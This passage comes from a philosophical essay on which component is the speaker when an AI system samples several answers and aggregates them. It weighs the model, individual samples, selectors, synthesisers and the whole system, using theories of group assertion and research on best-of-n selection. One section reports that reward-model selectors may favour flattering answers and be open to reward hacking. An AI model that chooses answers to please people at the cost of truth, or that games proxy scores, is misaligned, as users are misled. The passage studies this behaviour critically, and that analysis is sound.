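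He also rejects particular pieces of hardware as the speaker. A provider may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, so that no machine handles the whole conversation. One chip can also serve many conversations at once. If it ran samples 1 and 3 on 1001 at the same time, it would be giving both answers.

A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* cites Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world implement the cart, but customers can put things in it and find them there later, so it seems real enough. A service may also switch models in the middle of a conversation, apparently without replacing the thing the user is talking to, so Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of instances that inherit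 the conversation from one another. In the definition Congdon quotes, an instance succeeds an earlier one if it receives the earlier one's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as its own context.

### One message and many runs

Nobody seems to have applied this definition to parallel samples, but doing so is easy. The thread is a single line until the user asks about 1001. The system then gives the same conversation to five runs, so all five are successors of the last instance and the thread splits into five branches. How the thread continues depends on the text that enters the conversation.

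Suppose a selector returns sample 2 out of five. When the user writes again, the next instance receives the question and sample 2's answer, so it is the successor of sample 2 and of none of the others. A synthesiser reads all five samples before it writes, so the branches merge, and the conversation continues from its answer. Both results are fairly natural, and in both cases one run is the source of what the user reads.

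Voting is a more awkward case because only the word "no" enters the conversation, and none of the samples consisted of that word alone. If an instance's output is everything it wrote, the next instance is a successor to none of the five samples, and the thread has a gap where the answer appeared. This reading is probably too strict, because some systems drop a run's reasoning before the next turn even when there is only one run, and the definition would then break those threads at every message. If only the final answer counts as output, the next instance is equally a successor to samples 1, 2 and 4. But the last of Chalmers's criteria requires a single unified system, and three runs that never exchanged information don't look much like one.

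Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, and their reasons sharpen the contrast between selection and voting. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the first hundred involves 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). Some of what these links carry resembles intention. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it wrote the first word of that line. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such links hold a virtual instance together and that switching to another model breaks them, because the new model has to build its own internal states from the transcript.

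If the same model rereads the same transcript, it recreates nearly the same states. So when a system returns sample 2 in full and the user asks a follow-up question, the next run recreates more or less the states that produced the answer. After a vote, the next run has only "no" to reread, so it doesn't recreate the states behind the factorisations in samples 1 and 2. The five runs had the same states up to the end of the question but no connection to each other afterwards. A single run, unlike a set of parallel runs, has the sort of internal continuity that a speaker plausibly needs.

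Beckmann and Butlin also describe a position closer to the model view. A persona is a stable character that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that training reinforces. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that control which persona is active. On the "model-persona view", a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that shape its behaviour while one persona is active, so conversations with the same model and the same persona would all involve the same mind. This answers the objection that models behave incoherently across contexts, because most of the incoherence comes from changes of persona. It doesn't help with 1001, though, because the five samples disagreed even though they presumably all came from the assistant persona.

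Other critics doubt that a conversation belongs to anything on the machine side. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the companion that users seem to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion", because every step is a separate processing event and only the transcript links them. Congdon points out that one could swap models at every token and probably still get coherent text, so if threads exist at all, each lasts for only one token, which is too short to assert that 1001 is not prime.

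Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply to Birch that the character a user talks to exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each form expectations about the other, and that several models can help sustain it. They hold that the character has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts the conversation efficiently and accurately. Applied to aggregation, this would mean that the number of runs that produced the word "no" is irrelevant, because the character said it and samples that never entered the conversation are not part of the character. But the character is neither the model nor one of its samples, so anyone who accepts this account has to reject both the view that the model is the speaker and the view that a sample is.

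### Whether the discarded samples asserted anything

The view that a particular run speaks does best with a selector. The user receives sample 2 word for word, and one continuous process produced both the answer and the factorisation that supports it. If that run had any state resembling a belief that 1001 is not prime, the state matched the words. (Whether beliefs form within a run is partly a matter for experiment.)

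Sample 3, which answered "yes", is a problem for this view. It ran in the same way as sample 2, on the same question, and both had finished before the selector scored them. If writing an answer to the user's question was enough for sample 2 to make an assertion, it was enough for sample 3. The system would then have asserted that 1001 is prime, although nobody saw that answer, and a best-of-100 system would make 99 assertions that nobody sees every time it answered a question.

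It is more natural to think that an assertion has to be delivered, though the opposite view isn't absurd. Suppose five clerks each draft a reply to the same letter, believing that theirs will be sent, and a supervisor posts one of them. The clerk who wrote it has told the correspondent something, while the other four have only tried to. All five had the intention that assertion requires on Grice's account, so the account doesn't easily explain why four of them asserted nothing. Commitment theories explain the difference better, because the correspondent can't challenge a letter that never arrived.

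If delivery does matter, the run alone can't make its text an assertion, since sample 2 would have been the same text if the selector had discarded it. A defender of the sample view can accept this, because a person's assertion can also depend on whether a letter arrives. But the selector, unlike the postal service, read the candidates and picked the best one, which settled which answer the user would get. If the speaker is whatever settles that, sample 2 is not the speaker.

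If the discarded samples are like thoughts that a person considers and drops before speaking, they aren't assertions, just as a person doesn't assert that 1001 is prime by briefly considering the idea. But those thoughts would have to belong to some larger thinker, and sample 2 would be one of its thoughts too, so the speaker would be the larger thinker.

Neither version of the sample view works well when the system takes a vote. If each sample in the majority asserted the answer, there were three speakers on 1001, one of which supported its claim with a false remark about digits, and a vote over 512 samples could have hundreds of speakers. The alternative is that no sample asserted the answer, because the user received a bare "no" that was not the text of any run. No single run settled the outcome either, since in a vote of 300 to 212 the system would have returned the same answer if any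 one of the 300 had been left out.

### Training on the attempts before answering

The view that the model is the speaker has trouble because a vote's result is only a tendency, and the view that a sample is the speaker has trouble because no single run arrives at that result. Both problems would be smaller if a system made the model itself disposed to give the combined result, so that one ordinary run could express it. A system could try to do this by, for example, training the model on the samples before it answers.

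Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, built a system like this called TTT-Consolidate. It takes eight attempts at a problem and adds a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, to a model whose own weights stay fixed. It then trains the adapter for a few steps so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text of the attempts. After that, the adapted model writes a solution from the question alone. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, the training takes about two seconds.

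Training a model to imitate wrong attempts would normally make it repeat the mistakes. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues first prepared the adapter on a large collection of maths problems. They repeatedly trained the adapter on the attempts at a problem, measured how well the adapted model reproduced a good solution written by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, and adjusted the adapter's starting weights to improve the result. Given eight wrong attempts at each problem from the 2026 AIME competition, Qwen3-1.7B solved 26.7% of the problems with this preparation and 5.0% without it.

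They tested the system on ten sets of maths and science questions, using groups of attempts they had chosen because most or all were wrong. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, all eight wrong | Qwen3-4B, all eight wrong | Qwen3-1.7B, at most three right | Qwen3-4B, at most three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6 | 40.8 | 35.4 | 57.6 |
| Best other way of combining the attempts | 13.0 | 19.6 | 25.8 | about 35 |

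A vote scores 0 when all eight attempts are wrong, since it can only return an answer that some attempt reached. These figures don't show that wrong attempts are better than none, because when the same models ignored the attempts and reasoned for longer, they did about five points better than TTT-Consolidate did with eight wrong attempts. TTT-Consolidate did better than longer reasoning only when the groups could include some correct attempts, by about 7 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger.

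Another experiment tested whether TTT-Consolidate was just counting answers indirectly. Wu and colleagues took groups in which most attempts were right and swapped the final answers, so that the majority answer was wrong but the reasoning was unchanged. A model that read the attempts as text, and had been trained for this task with reinforcement learning, lost up to 64 points. TTT-Consolidate lost between 5 and 17, so it seems to depend much more on the reasoning than on the answer counts. It also depends on training on the attempts together. One adapter trained on all eight attempts reached 22.0% accuracy, compared with 11.7% when the researchers trained a separate adapter on each attempt and let the eight adapted models vote.

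After the training, what the system learned from the attempts is part of how the adapted model is disposed to answer, and a single run writes both the answer and its reasons. Wu and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over eight samples from the adapted model improved accuracy by only about one point. Since one run does nearly as well as the majority, there is much less need to explain why the majority should count as what the model says.

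The experiments don't quite show a model learning from its own samples, though, because the attempts came from a pool of five models that included the one that answered. In the groups where every attempt was wrong, about half came from the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. This may not matter much to who is speaking. A mathematician who studies eight failed proofs by colleagues and then finds a correct one asserts the theorem herself, and the colleagues are at most her sources.

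It is less clear which model has learned something. The system prepares a fresh adapter for each problem, so anyone who identifies a model with its exact weights must accept that each problem produces a new model. Chalmers's notion of a thread also gives an odd result. The final run's answer depends largely on the eight attempts, but the final run isn't the successor of any of the runs that wrote them, because they affected it through its weights and not through the conversation.

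## The view that whatever chooses the final answer is the speaker

Most systems pass the samples to an aggregator without changing the model's weights. In the 1001 example, the five samples gave two different answers, and the user received "no" because of how the aggregator handled them. One might therefore say that the samples only propose answers and the aggregator puts one of them forward as true. In the story of the five clerks, the speaker would be the supervisor who decided which letter to post. Nobody seems to have defended this view of AI systems in print, but it is attractive because it gives the answer a single speaker and explains why the discarded samples assert nothing.

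An example in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) shows how much can depend on the aggregator. Someone buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price, so the right total is $64. Of six samples, three answered 50, two answered 64 and one answered 12.5. Choosing the most common answer returns 50. Kang and colleagues also scored each sample by how sharply the model's probabilities had favoured particular tokens while it wrote, and choosing the highest-scoring sample returns 12.5. A third rule gives the highest-scoring sample six votes, the next five, and so on down to one. The answer 64 then wins with nine votes, against six for each of the others. All three rules used the same samples, so the samples alone can't explain which answer a user would receive.

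### How far selection can move an answer

A selector can turn an answer that the model rarely gives into the system's usual answer. Suppose an answer appears in 2% of samples, and a best-of-n system draws 64 samples and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that none of the 64 contains the answer is 0.98 to the power 64, or about 27%, so it appears at least once about 73% of the time. A selector that always scores this answer highest will therefore return it about 73% of the time, while one that always scores it lowest will almost never return it. A vote over the same samples would also almost never return it if some other answer is much more common.

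Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability that best-of-n returns output y is

$$P_n(y \mid q) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n$$

where F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For y to win, all n samples must score no higher than y, which happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. The second term removes the cases in which they all score lower, because then none of them was y. In the example, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.98, which gives the same 73%.

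Selecting from n samples can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, because an answer can't be chosen unless at least one sample contains it. An answer the model never gives therefore can't be chosen, and one that appears in one sample in 10,000 has at most a 0.64% chance of being chosen from 64 samples, however high its score.

Beirami and colleagues also limit the overall shift away from the model, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each output, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the system and its probability under the model. It then averages these logarithms over what the system returns. The result is zero if selection changes nothing, and in general

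$$D(P_n \,\|\, P) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 64 samples the limit is 3.17, so on a geometric average the system makes the outputs it returns at most about 24 times as likely as the model does. Earlier papers had treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high. In their example, the model has two equally likely outputs, so selection can at most double the probability of the better one. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n.

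A selector therefore changes the output greatly only when it favours answers the model rarely produces. In such cases it is hard to treat the model as the speaker, because it would hardly ever have given that answer in a single run. But a sieve that lets through only the smallest 2% of stones changes the output just as much, and a sieve doesn't assert anything. Whether an aggregator could assert something must also depend on what its choices respond to.

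### How much aggregators grasp

Code that counts matching strings is at the bottom of the scale. The voting program used in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) compares the raw text of the answers, so two ways of writing the same number can split the vote. It would count nonsense words equally well. The scoring rule that picked 12.5 for the glasses is no better in this respect, because it uses only token probabilities.

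More elaborate code can overturn a majority without understanding anything. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples per question and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer, but a group that disagrees internally keeps only part of its vote. The rest goes to groups whose reasoning is similar, as measured by a program that turns texts into lists of numbers. On one philosophy question, this reversed a 10 to 6 majority for a wrong answer. Across MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a plain majority vote. The code determines which answer the user gets by calculating agreement and similarity, but it has nothing resembling a belief about philosophy and couldn't defend the answer.

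Unit tests and proof checkers apply a standard of correctness. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Either may be more reliable than any person, but neither checks whether the program or theorem is what the user wanted. A proof checker will accept a valid proof about 1003 when the question was about 1001, unless someone has given it the right statement to check.

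Running code can still be a very good way to choose. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took a vote over 16 samples on each of 150 competition problems and then had the same model write eight programs to solve each problem. If at least six programs produced the same answer and it differed from the vote, that answer replaced the vote's. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. But Ma and Zhang point out that a successful run shows only that the program ran, and a program can run while solving the wrong problem. Reliability alone also doesn't make something an asserter, since a thermometer can be reliable without asserting anything.

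A learned reward model, a network trained to score answers, is harder to classify. It processes the meaning of a text in some sense, but perhaps not the part that matters. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had two reward models score the same solutions to maths problems with and without the question, and measured how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. Hiding the question lowered this ranking accuracy only from 0.74 to 0.70 for one model and from 0.81 to 0.79 for the other. Much of the score must therefore depend on the solution alone, though a worked solution often repeats a good part of the question. Substituting a question from another problem lowered accuracy to 0.61 and 0.64, so the scores did depend partly on whether question and solution matched. A reward model of this kind returns only a number and can't give a reason or withdraw a claim, so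 it seems closer to a filter than to an asserter.

A language model acting as a judge can also compare the five samples on 1001, work out that the digits don't add up to a multiple of 3, and give a reason for choosing sample 2. If chatbots can assert anything, the judge probably asserts that sample 2 is the best. But this assertion is addressed to the program that displays the result. The user never sees it and instead reads a sentence about 1001 that the judge didn't write.

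A synthesiser has the strongest claim to be the speaker, because it decides the content, writes it in a form meant for the user and can state its reasons in the same text. The strength of that claim depends on how much the synthesiser contributes, since one that only rewords the best sample is little more than a selector.

### What synthesisers contribute

A selector can correct a wrong vote only if the right answer is among the samples. In Ma and Zhang's experiments, the samples included the right answer in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, correcting the vote required generating a new answer.

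Even when one of the samples is right, an aggregator may have to choose it over a more common wrong answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, AggLM, to do this. They gave it a problem with eight attempted solutions, told it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas, and rewarded it only if its final answer was correct. The training mixed easier problems with many on which most of the attempts were wrong. On AIME 2025, single samples were right 35.7% of the time, a vote over eight samples 45.9% and AggLM 50.0%. Selection by a reward model about 40 times AggLM's size reached only 40.4%. AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when even the most common answer had few votes.

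Other systems also recover right answers that a plain vote would lose. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that its synthesis step did so in 22% to 41% of such cases. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports recovery rates of 65% on GSM8K and 82% on a set of competition problems, well above those of an ordinary model judge. Its system also kept the right answer in more than 90% of cases where the majority had it, so it wasn't just picking minority answers. On long tasks with many steps and tools, *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports an average score of 47.9% for a synthesiser that reads eight runs, compared with 32.8% for a vote.

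*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes a model trained to search large collections of documents. The system runs the model several times in parallel, then gives the final answers to another run of the same model, which can also use the search tool. One of the tests, PMBench, has 57 questions about internal company notes, and the score is the share of expected facts that an answer covers. With five parallel runs, the last run's answer was better than all five individual answers 23.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the last run did more than select an answer, but weaker evidence that it discovered anything, because merging incomplete answers can be enough to beat each of them on such a test.

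In an example from Zhao and colleagues, AggLM had to find the area of a region in space, and none of the attempts it was given was correct. In its reasoning, it calculated 510, noted that other attempts had reached 15, 28 and 508, and considered switching to 508. It settled on 510, which is correct, but wrote that it wasn't sure. Its final solution derives 510 step by step and expresses no doubt. AggLM rejected every answer it had received, so none of the earlier runs could be the one that asserted 510.

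Successes like this don't prove that the samples helped, since the synthesiser may have solved the problem again. Farmanfarmaian tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model not specially trained in synthesis. In one run the model read four attempts before answering, and in another it solved the same problem from scratch. The table gives accuracy in per cent on problems from two 2025 competitions.

| Correct attempts among the four | Synthesis | Fresh solution | Vote |
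|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four attempts were wrong, reading them did the synthesiser more harm than good. On the AIME problems in this group, 85% of its wrong answers matched one of the attempts, compared with 37% for runs that hadn't seen the attempts. The synthesiser apparently often adopted one of their answers. The same model could combine attempts in a simple case, though. When the answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong attempt, it was right 77% of the time with the attempts' reasoning and never without it. The synthesiser's lead over a fresh solution when one attempt was correct wasn't statistically secure, nor was the vote's lead over synthesis in the last row.

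A synthesiser may not need to contribute much to an answer in order to assert it. A person who repeats what a colleague told them still asserts it, even if they did no work of their own. On MacFarlane's account, they can pass some of the duty to defend it back to the colleague. The synthesiser in *PARALLELMUSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is in a similar position. It receives condensed reports of the earlier runs, with instructions not to rely on agreement alone, and makes no searches of its own. KARL's synthesiser can check a disputed fact for itself, so it has less excuse for passing on a mistake.

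The aggregator is not always a speaker distinct from the model. KARL uses the same model to write the samples and to combine them, and Zhao and colleagues found that one model trained for both jobs did about as well as two separate ones. In such a system, saying that the aggregator speaks amounts to saying that the model's last run speaks. This is a better version of the view that a sample is the speaker, because the last run receives the other samples as input and the system doesn't discard its answer.

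### When choosing words means endorsing them

Selectors don't write anything, so this view is true only if choosing an answer is enough to assert it. A selector that returns sample 2 word for word resembles someone reposting a message on a social network. Frigerio and Tenchini (2023) note that the person who reposts can't change a word of the original or attribute it to anybody else. Marsili (2021), in *Retweeting*, rejects what he calls the naive view that reposting a message endorses it, and argues that a repost is an unusual form of quotation that points to the original content. In an example from the Prindle Institute's *Retweets, Endorsements, and Indirect Speech Acts*, someone posts a promise to clean their partner's house every day in August, and a friend who reposts it hasn't promised to clean anything. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Online Communication* suggests that reposting characteristically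 aims to amplify a message, whereas assertion characteristically aims to inform.

Reposting a message does not amount to asserting it, but a repost shows who wrote the original, while a selected sample usually arrives without a label. The user sees one answer and doesn't know that others were generated. Someone who answers a question by reciting a sentence from an encyclopaedia, without mentioning the encyclopaedia, has asserted that sentence themselves. The missing label makes it more natural to look for a speaker behind the selection, although the selector didn't decide to leave the label out.

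The reason for a choice matters too. The editor of a poetry anthology chooses poems for their quality as poems, and so endorses none of the claims in them. The editor of a handbook of drug doses may also have written none of the entries, but readers rely on that editor to choose correct figures, so including a dose looks much more like vouching for it.

Random text is the clearest case. Suppose a program prints millions of random letters, and someone who wants to tell a friend whether 1001 is prime searches the output until they find "1001 is not prime", then sends the friend that line. The program meant nothing by those letters, so if anyone asserts the sentence, the searcher does, and it seems clear that they do, even though they wrote none of it. But someone who can't read English and sends the same line because the letters look attractive has asserted nothing about 1001.

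These cases suggest that choosing words amounts to endorsing them if the chooser understands the words, picks them because they seem true, and offers them as an answer rather than as somebody else's remark. Code that counts strings doesn't understand them. A proof checker accepts a proof for the right sort of reason but doesn't understand what the theorem is about. A model judge may well understand the samples and choose the one it finds most convincing. But separate code offers the result to the user, and the judge may have no information about how that code presents it.

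Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring sample even if every score is very low, which also counts against treating its selection as an endorsement. Suppose a verifier gives five samples probabilities of 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 of being correct. The system returns the first, even though the verifier gives it a 78% chance of being wrong. Similarly, a student who thinks every option in a multiple-choice exam is unlikely and ticks the most likely one is guessing, and it would be odd to say that they vouch for it. A selector that returned nothing when every score fell below a threshold would be closer to endorsing the answers it did return, because its choice would depend on how good an answer was as well as how it compared with the others.

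### Selectors that may track approval

Many reward models learn from people's ratings of answers, and people sometimes prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one. A selector trained to predict approval may therefore choose answers because they please people, not because they are true. If so, it is harder to claim that the selector endorses the answers it chooses. It may also fail Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that an asserter's outputs have a descriptive function, because its outputs would count as successful when people liked them.

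One reply is that a person who aims to please can still make assertions. A flatterer who says whatever the listener wants to hear makes assertions, and some of them are lies. But a flatterer understands what it is for a claim to be true and knows that the listener will take the flattery as true. A reward model that only predicts ratings may have no such understanding, so the reply does little to show that it makes assertions.

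A better reply is that approval is only one possible training target. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on whether solutions reached the right answer, and AggLM's reward depended only on correctness. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a model that aggregates its own samples. The objection therefore applies only to some selectors. It is hardest to avoid for questions about taste, politics or personal advice, where there is often no agreed answer to train on.

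Even a selector trained for correctness learns only an imperfect proxy for it, and the proxy's errors matter more as more samples are drawn. With 64 samples, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the scores. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens if each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, more samples keep helping. If very large errors are common enough, an extremely high score mostly reflects a large error, and the winner ends up no better than a random sample. If the errors are also larger for bad answers than for good ones, the winner can be worse than a random sample.

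They found this less often than the theory might suggest. They examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with up to 32 samples per question. In six of them, all involving writing computer programs, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One reward model's accuracy was highest with two samples and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others were less accurate than picking a sample at random, however many samples they chose from, and the gap reached 17 points with 32 samples.

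*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots, where choosing at random among high-scoring candidates helped modestly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced the problem without eliminating it.

These results show that a selector's scores don't always match whether the answers are correct. The experiments measured correctness, not how much anybody liked the answers, so they don't show that the scores follow approval instead. For most of the selectors Gui and colleagues tested, a high score was still a reasonable sign of a correct answer. That makes those selectors useful filters, but the case for treating them as speakers was already weak for other reasons.

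Regardless of how good the aggregator is, the view has another difficulty because many systems have no single component that chooses the final answer. In Ma and Zhang's design, the vote supplies a default answer, eight programs may supply another, and a rule replaces the default only if enough programs agree. If five programs agree, the user gets the programs' answer when the threshold is five and the vote's answer when it is six. The programs, the vote and the threshold all affect the result, and the researchers set the threshold.

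## The view that the whole system is the speaker

If the samples, the vote and a threshold all help to determine an answer, it seems arbitrary to credit any one of them with asserting it. One could instead credit the whole system, as people often do with organisations. A court can issue a ruling, and a company can deny an accusation, even if no single person inside settled the whole statement. Whether the comparison holds depends on what allows an organisation to speak, and on whether a system made up of a model, its samples, an aggregator and some code has enough of the same features.

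### How groups assert things

*Group Assertion* (Lackey 2017) describes two ways for a group to assert something. In one, coordinated group assertion, the members coordinate their individual acts so that they all reasonably intend to convey the claim jointly. Lackey's example is a tour group stranded on a desert island whose members spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. Researchers who compose a sentence together also make a coordinated assertion, but if each of them writes a different part of an article, Lackey counts the result as only a collection of individual assertions.

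Lackey thinks authority-based group assertion, in which a group asserts something through a spokesperson, is far more common. The spokesperson must reasonably intend to convey the claim, have the authority to speak for the group on that subject, and speak by virtue of that authority. Suppose the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and tells them its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. At a press conference, someone asks whether smoking causes disease X. Nobody at the company has heard of disease X, but the spokesperson says smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this, although none of its members has asserted it or has any belief about it.

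Lackey denies that the spokesperson has made an ordinary assertion, because the usual standards for assertion don't apply to spokespersons. Someone who asserts a claim should have good grounds for it, whereas a spokesperson should say whatever best reflects the group's view, even when there is evidence against it. Anyone who wants reasons for the claim should ask the group. Townsend accepts this part of Lackey's argument.

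Her account of group belief is much stricter. According to *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), she holds that a group believes something if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members (roughly, those with a say in its decisions) believe it, and their combined grounds are not substantively incoherent. Philip Morris therefore asserts that smoking doesn't cause disease X without believing it. Lackey explains the difference by what people can delegate. I can authorise a lawyer to speak or even lie for me, but not to believe something for me. A parent who wants to eat "wherever my daughter wants to go" lets the daughter decide, but the daughter's wish is still only her own.

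The two accounts can easily lead to different conclusions about a composite system. Three of the five samples on 1001 answered "no". If those runs had beliefs, the system may believe the answer too, provided that 60% is a significant percentage and the three runs' grounds fit together. But if a selector returns an answer that only 2% of the samples reached, the system doesn't believe it on Lackey's account, even if it has asserted it. Shokri, another philosopher who has written on group belief, sets a stricter condition, under which most members must also believe that most of the others share the belief. Independent samples would always fail this condition because they have no information about one another.

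### Who would be the members and the spokesperson

Lackey was writing about people, but a footnote in her paper describes a case much like a vote. Three committee members each upload a different piece of information to an automated system, which combines the pieces and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view. No member knows the result. Lackey thinks that, strictly speaking, the committee hasn't asserted the conclusion, because nobody intends to convey it. She adds that the committee could learn the conclusion by reading the report, which would be odd if the report were the committee's own assertion.

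The vote on 1001 is slightly different, because three samples wrote "no". On a deflationary view, which Lackey rejects, a group asserts whatever enough of its members assert, so three out of five might be enough. Her coordinated assertion requires more. The tourists on the beach know about one another and are trying to produce one message. Five samples with no sign of one another's existence are more like five strangers who happen to receive the same letter, even if each sample intends to tell the user something.

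When a selector picks sample 2, that sample is not the system's spokesperson, even though the user reads its words. A spokesperson has the job before speaking, and the selector picked sample 2 after it had finished. Even if all five samples had provisional authority from the start and the selector decided whose words would count, a spokesperson must also speak by virtue of that authority, and nothing in sample 2 depended on representing a group. Similarly, if a firm asks five job applicants the same question and publishes one applicant's reply as company policy, that applicant was never the firm's spokesperson, though the firm may well have asserted something by publishing the reply.

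A synthesiser fits the role better. It reads what the other runs wrote, addresses the user and has some freedom over the content, like the spokesperson at the press conference. Nothing in the samples authorises it to speak for them, but Lackey's account doesn't require a group's members to authorise their spokesperson. In another of her examples, a police chief with the sole power to appoint a spokesperson chooses a woman, Jane. She speaks for the department even though, out of sexism, the other officers reject her appointment and the public refuses to listen to her. A spokesperson's authority can also come from tradition, a lack of objections or even coercion.

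A bigger problem is that the synthesiser's authority comes from outside the group. The police chief appoints Jane under the department's own rules, but a developer appoints the synthesiser, and no part of the composite system can dismiss it. Lackey may allow even this, since she suggests that parents might have the authority to make assertions for very young children, who never gave them that authority.

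Lackey's argument about the standards for spokespersons is harder to answer. A spokesperson should reflect the group's view, but developers usually want a synthesiser to find the right answer. AggLM's training rewarded only correct answers, and in the problem about the area of a region it rejected every attempt the supposed group had written. The Philip Morris spokesperson, by contrast, extended the company's existing policy to a new disease. By Lackey's test, such a synthesiser seems to speak for itself, if it speaks at all. A synthesiser instructed to report faithfully what most of the samples concluded would be a better spokesperson, though its answers would probably be less accurate.

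### Commitment in place of intention

Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, thinks that Lackey's definitions count too much as assertion. He imagines a company, Nicotella, which discovers that the batteries in its e-cigarettes can explode. Its adverts state only that the smoke is safe, hoping customers will conclude that the devices are safe. On Lackey's definition, Nicotella asserts that the devices are safe because it intends to convey this, but Marsili thinks the company only implies it. On his own definition, a group asserts a claim when a spokesperson explicitly expresses it, presents it as true and commits the group to it, with the authority to do so. Commitment here combines Brandom's duty to defend a claim with Peirce's liability to penalties, which can include a damaged reputation.

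For groups without a spokesperson, Marsili requires the members to do all this together and intentionally. But a footnote in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* allows readers to drop the word "intentionally" if they think that a group can assert something without intending to. The lack of a joint intention among the samples then no longer matters. "No" is explicit enough as a reply to a question, and the user will naturally take it as true, so whether the composite system asserts the answer depends only on whether it can carry the commitment.

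The composite system is quite a good candidate for the speaker as far as reputation goes. OpenAI's record score on BrowseComp, for instance, is for Sol running with several agents, so a user who wants to know how far to trust such answers needs the track record of the whole system. But a system can have a track record without having anything to lose, and not all the parts that produced "no" on 1001 can give reasons for it, since one of them is just a vote counter.

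Lackey and Marsili both divide group assertion into two kinds. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects this division because it leaves out some "radically collaborative assertions" by research groups and wrongly includes groups that are only proxies for an individual. (An example would presumably be a team of lawyers who draft a statement together for one client.) Garibay Garcia instead requires only that the speakers, alone or together, exercise an authority to assert on the group's behalf.

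Most aggregators do badly on this condition. Code that counts answers doesn't exercise authority, and neither does a sample whose text would have been the same if the selector had ignored it. A synthesiser might meet the condition but, as the example of the lawyers suggests, all the parts of a composite system could be working together as a proxy for somebody outside it, such as the provider. The assertion then wouldn't belong to the system.

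In a doctoral thesis, *Groups can speak* (2025), Garibay Garcia also argues that Lackey can't combine her views on assertion and belief. If groups have speech acts over and above those of their members, they must have mental states over and above their members' too, and whatever carries a group's belief may even lie outside the members. A defender of the composite system could use this to argue that the stored tally of 3 to 2 carries the system's belief that 1001 is not prime. But the tally alone seems too little to count as a belief, because a belief should affect what its owner goes on to do, and whether the tally has any such effect depends on the rest of the system.

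### Whether the system is an agent

In their 2011 book on group agency, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked what a group needs in order to be an agent in its own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their three conditions:

- It represents the world as being a certain way, and so has something like beliefs.
- It has goals, or something like desires for the world to be a certain way.
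- It can act on its surroundings to achieve the goals, guided by the beliefs.

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that List and Pettit regard the three conditions as jointly sufficient. Consciousness isn't one of them, and a simple robot that finds fallen bottles on a table and stands them upright can qualify as an agent. List even describes companies and states as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. But the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at the same time are not a group agent, because treating them as one doesn't help explain what they do.

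In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) puts more weight on flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it isn't an agent, because an agent has to change what it does as circumstances change. Similarly, strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together without becoming a group agent, because nothing in their organisation determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff.

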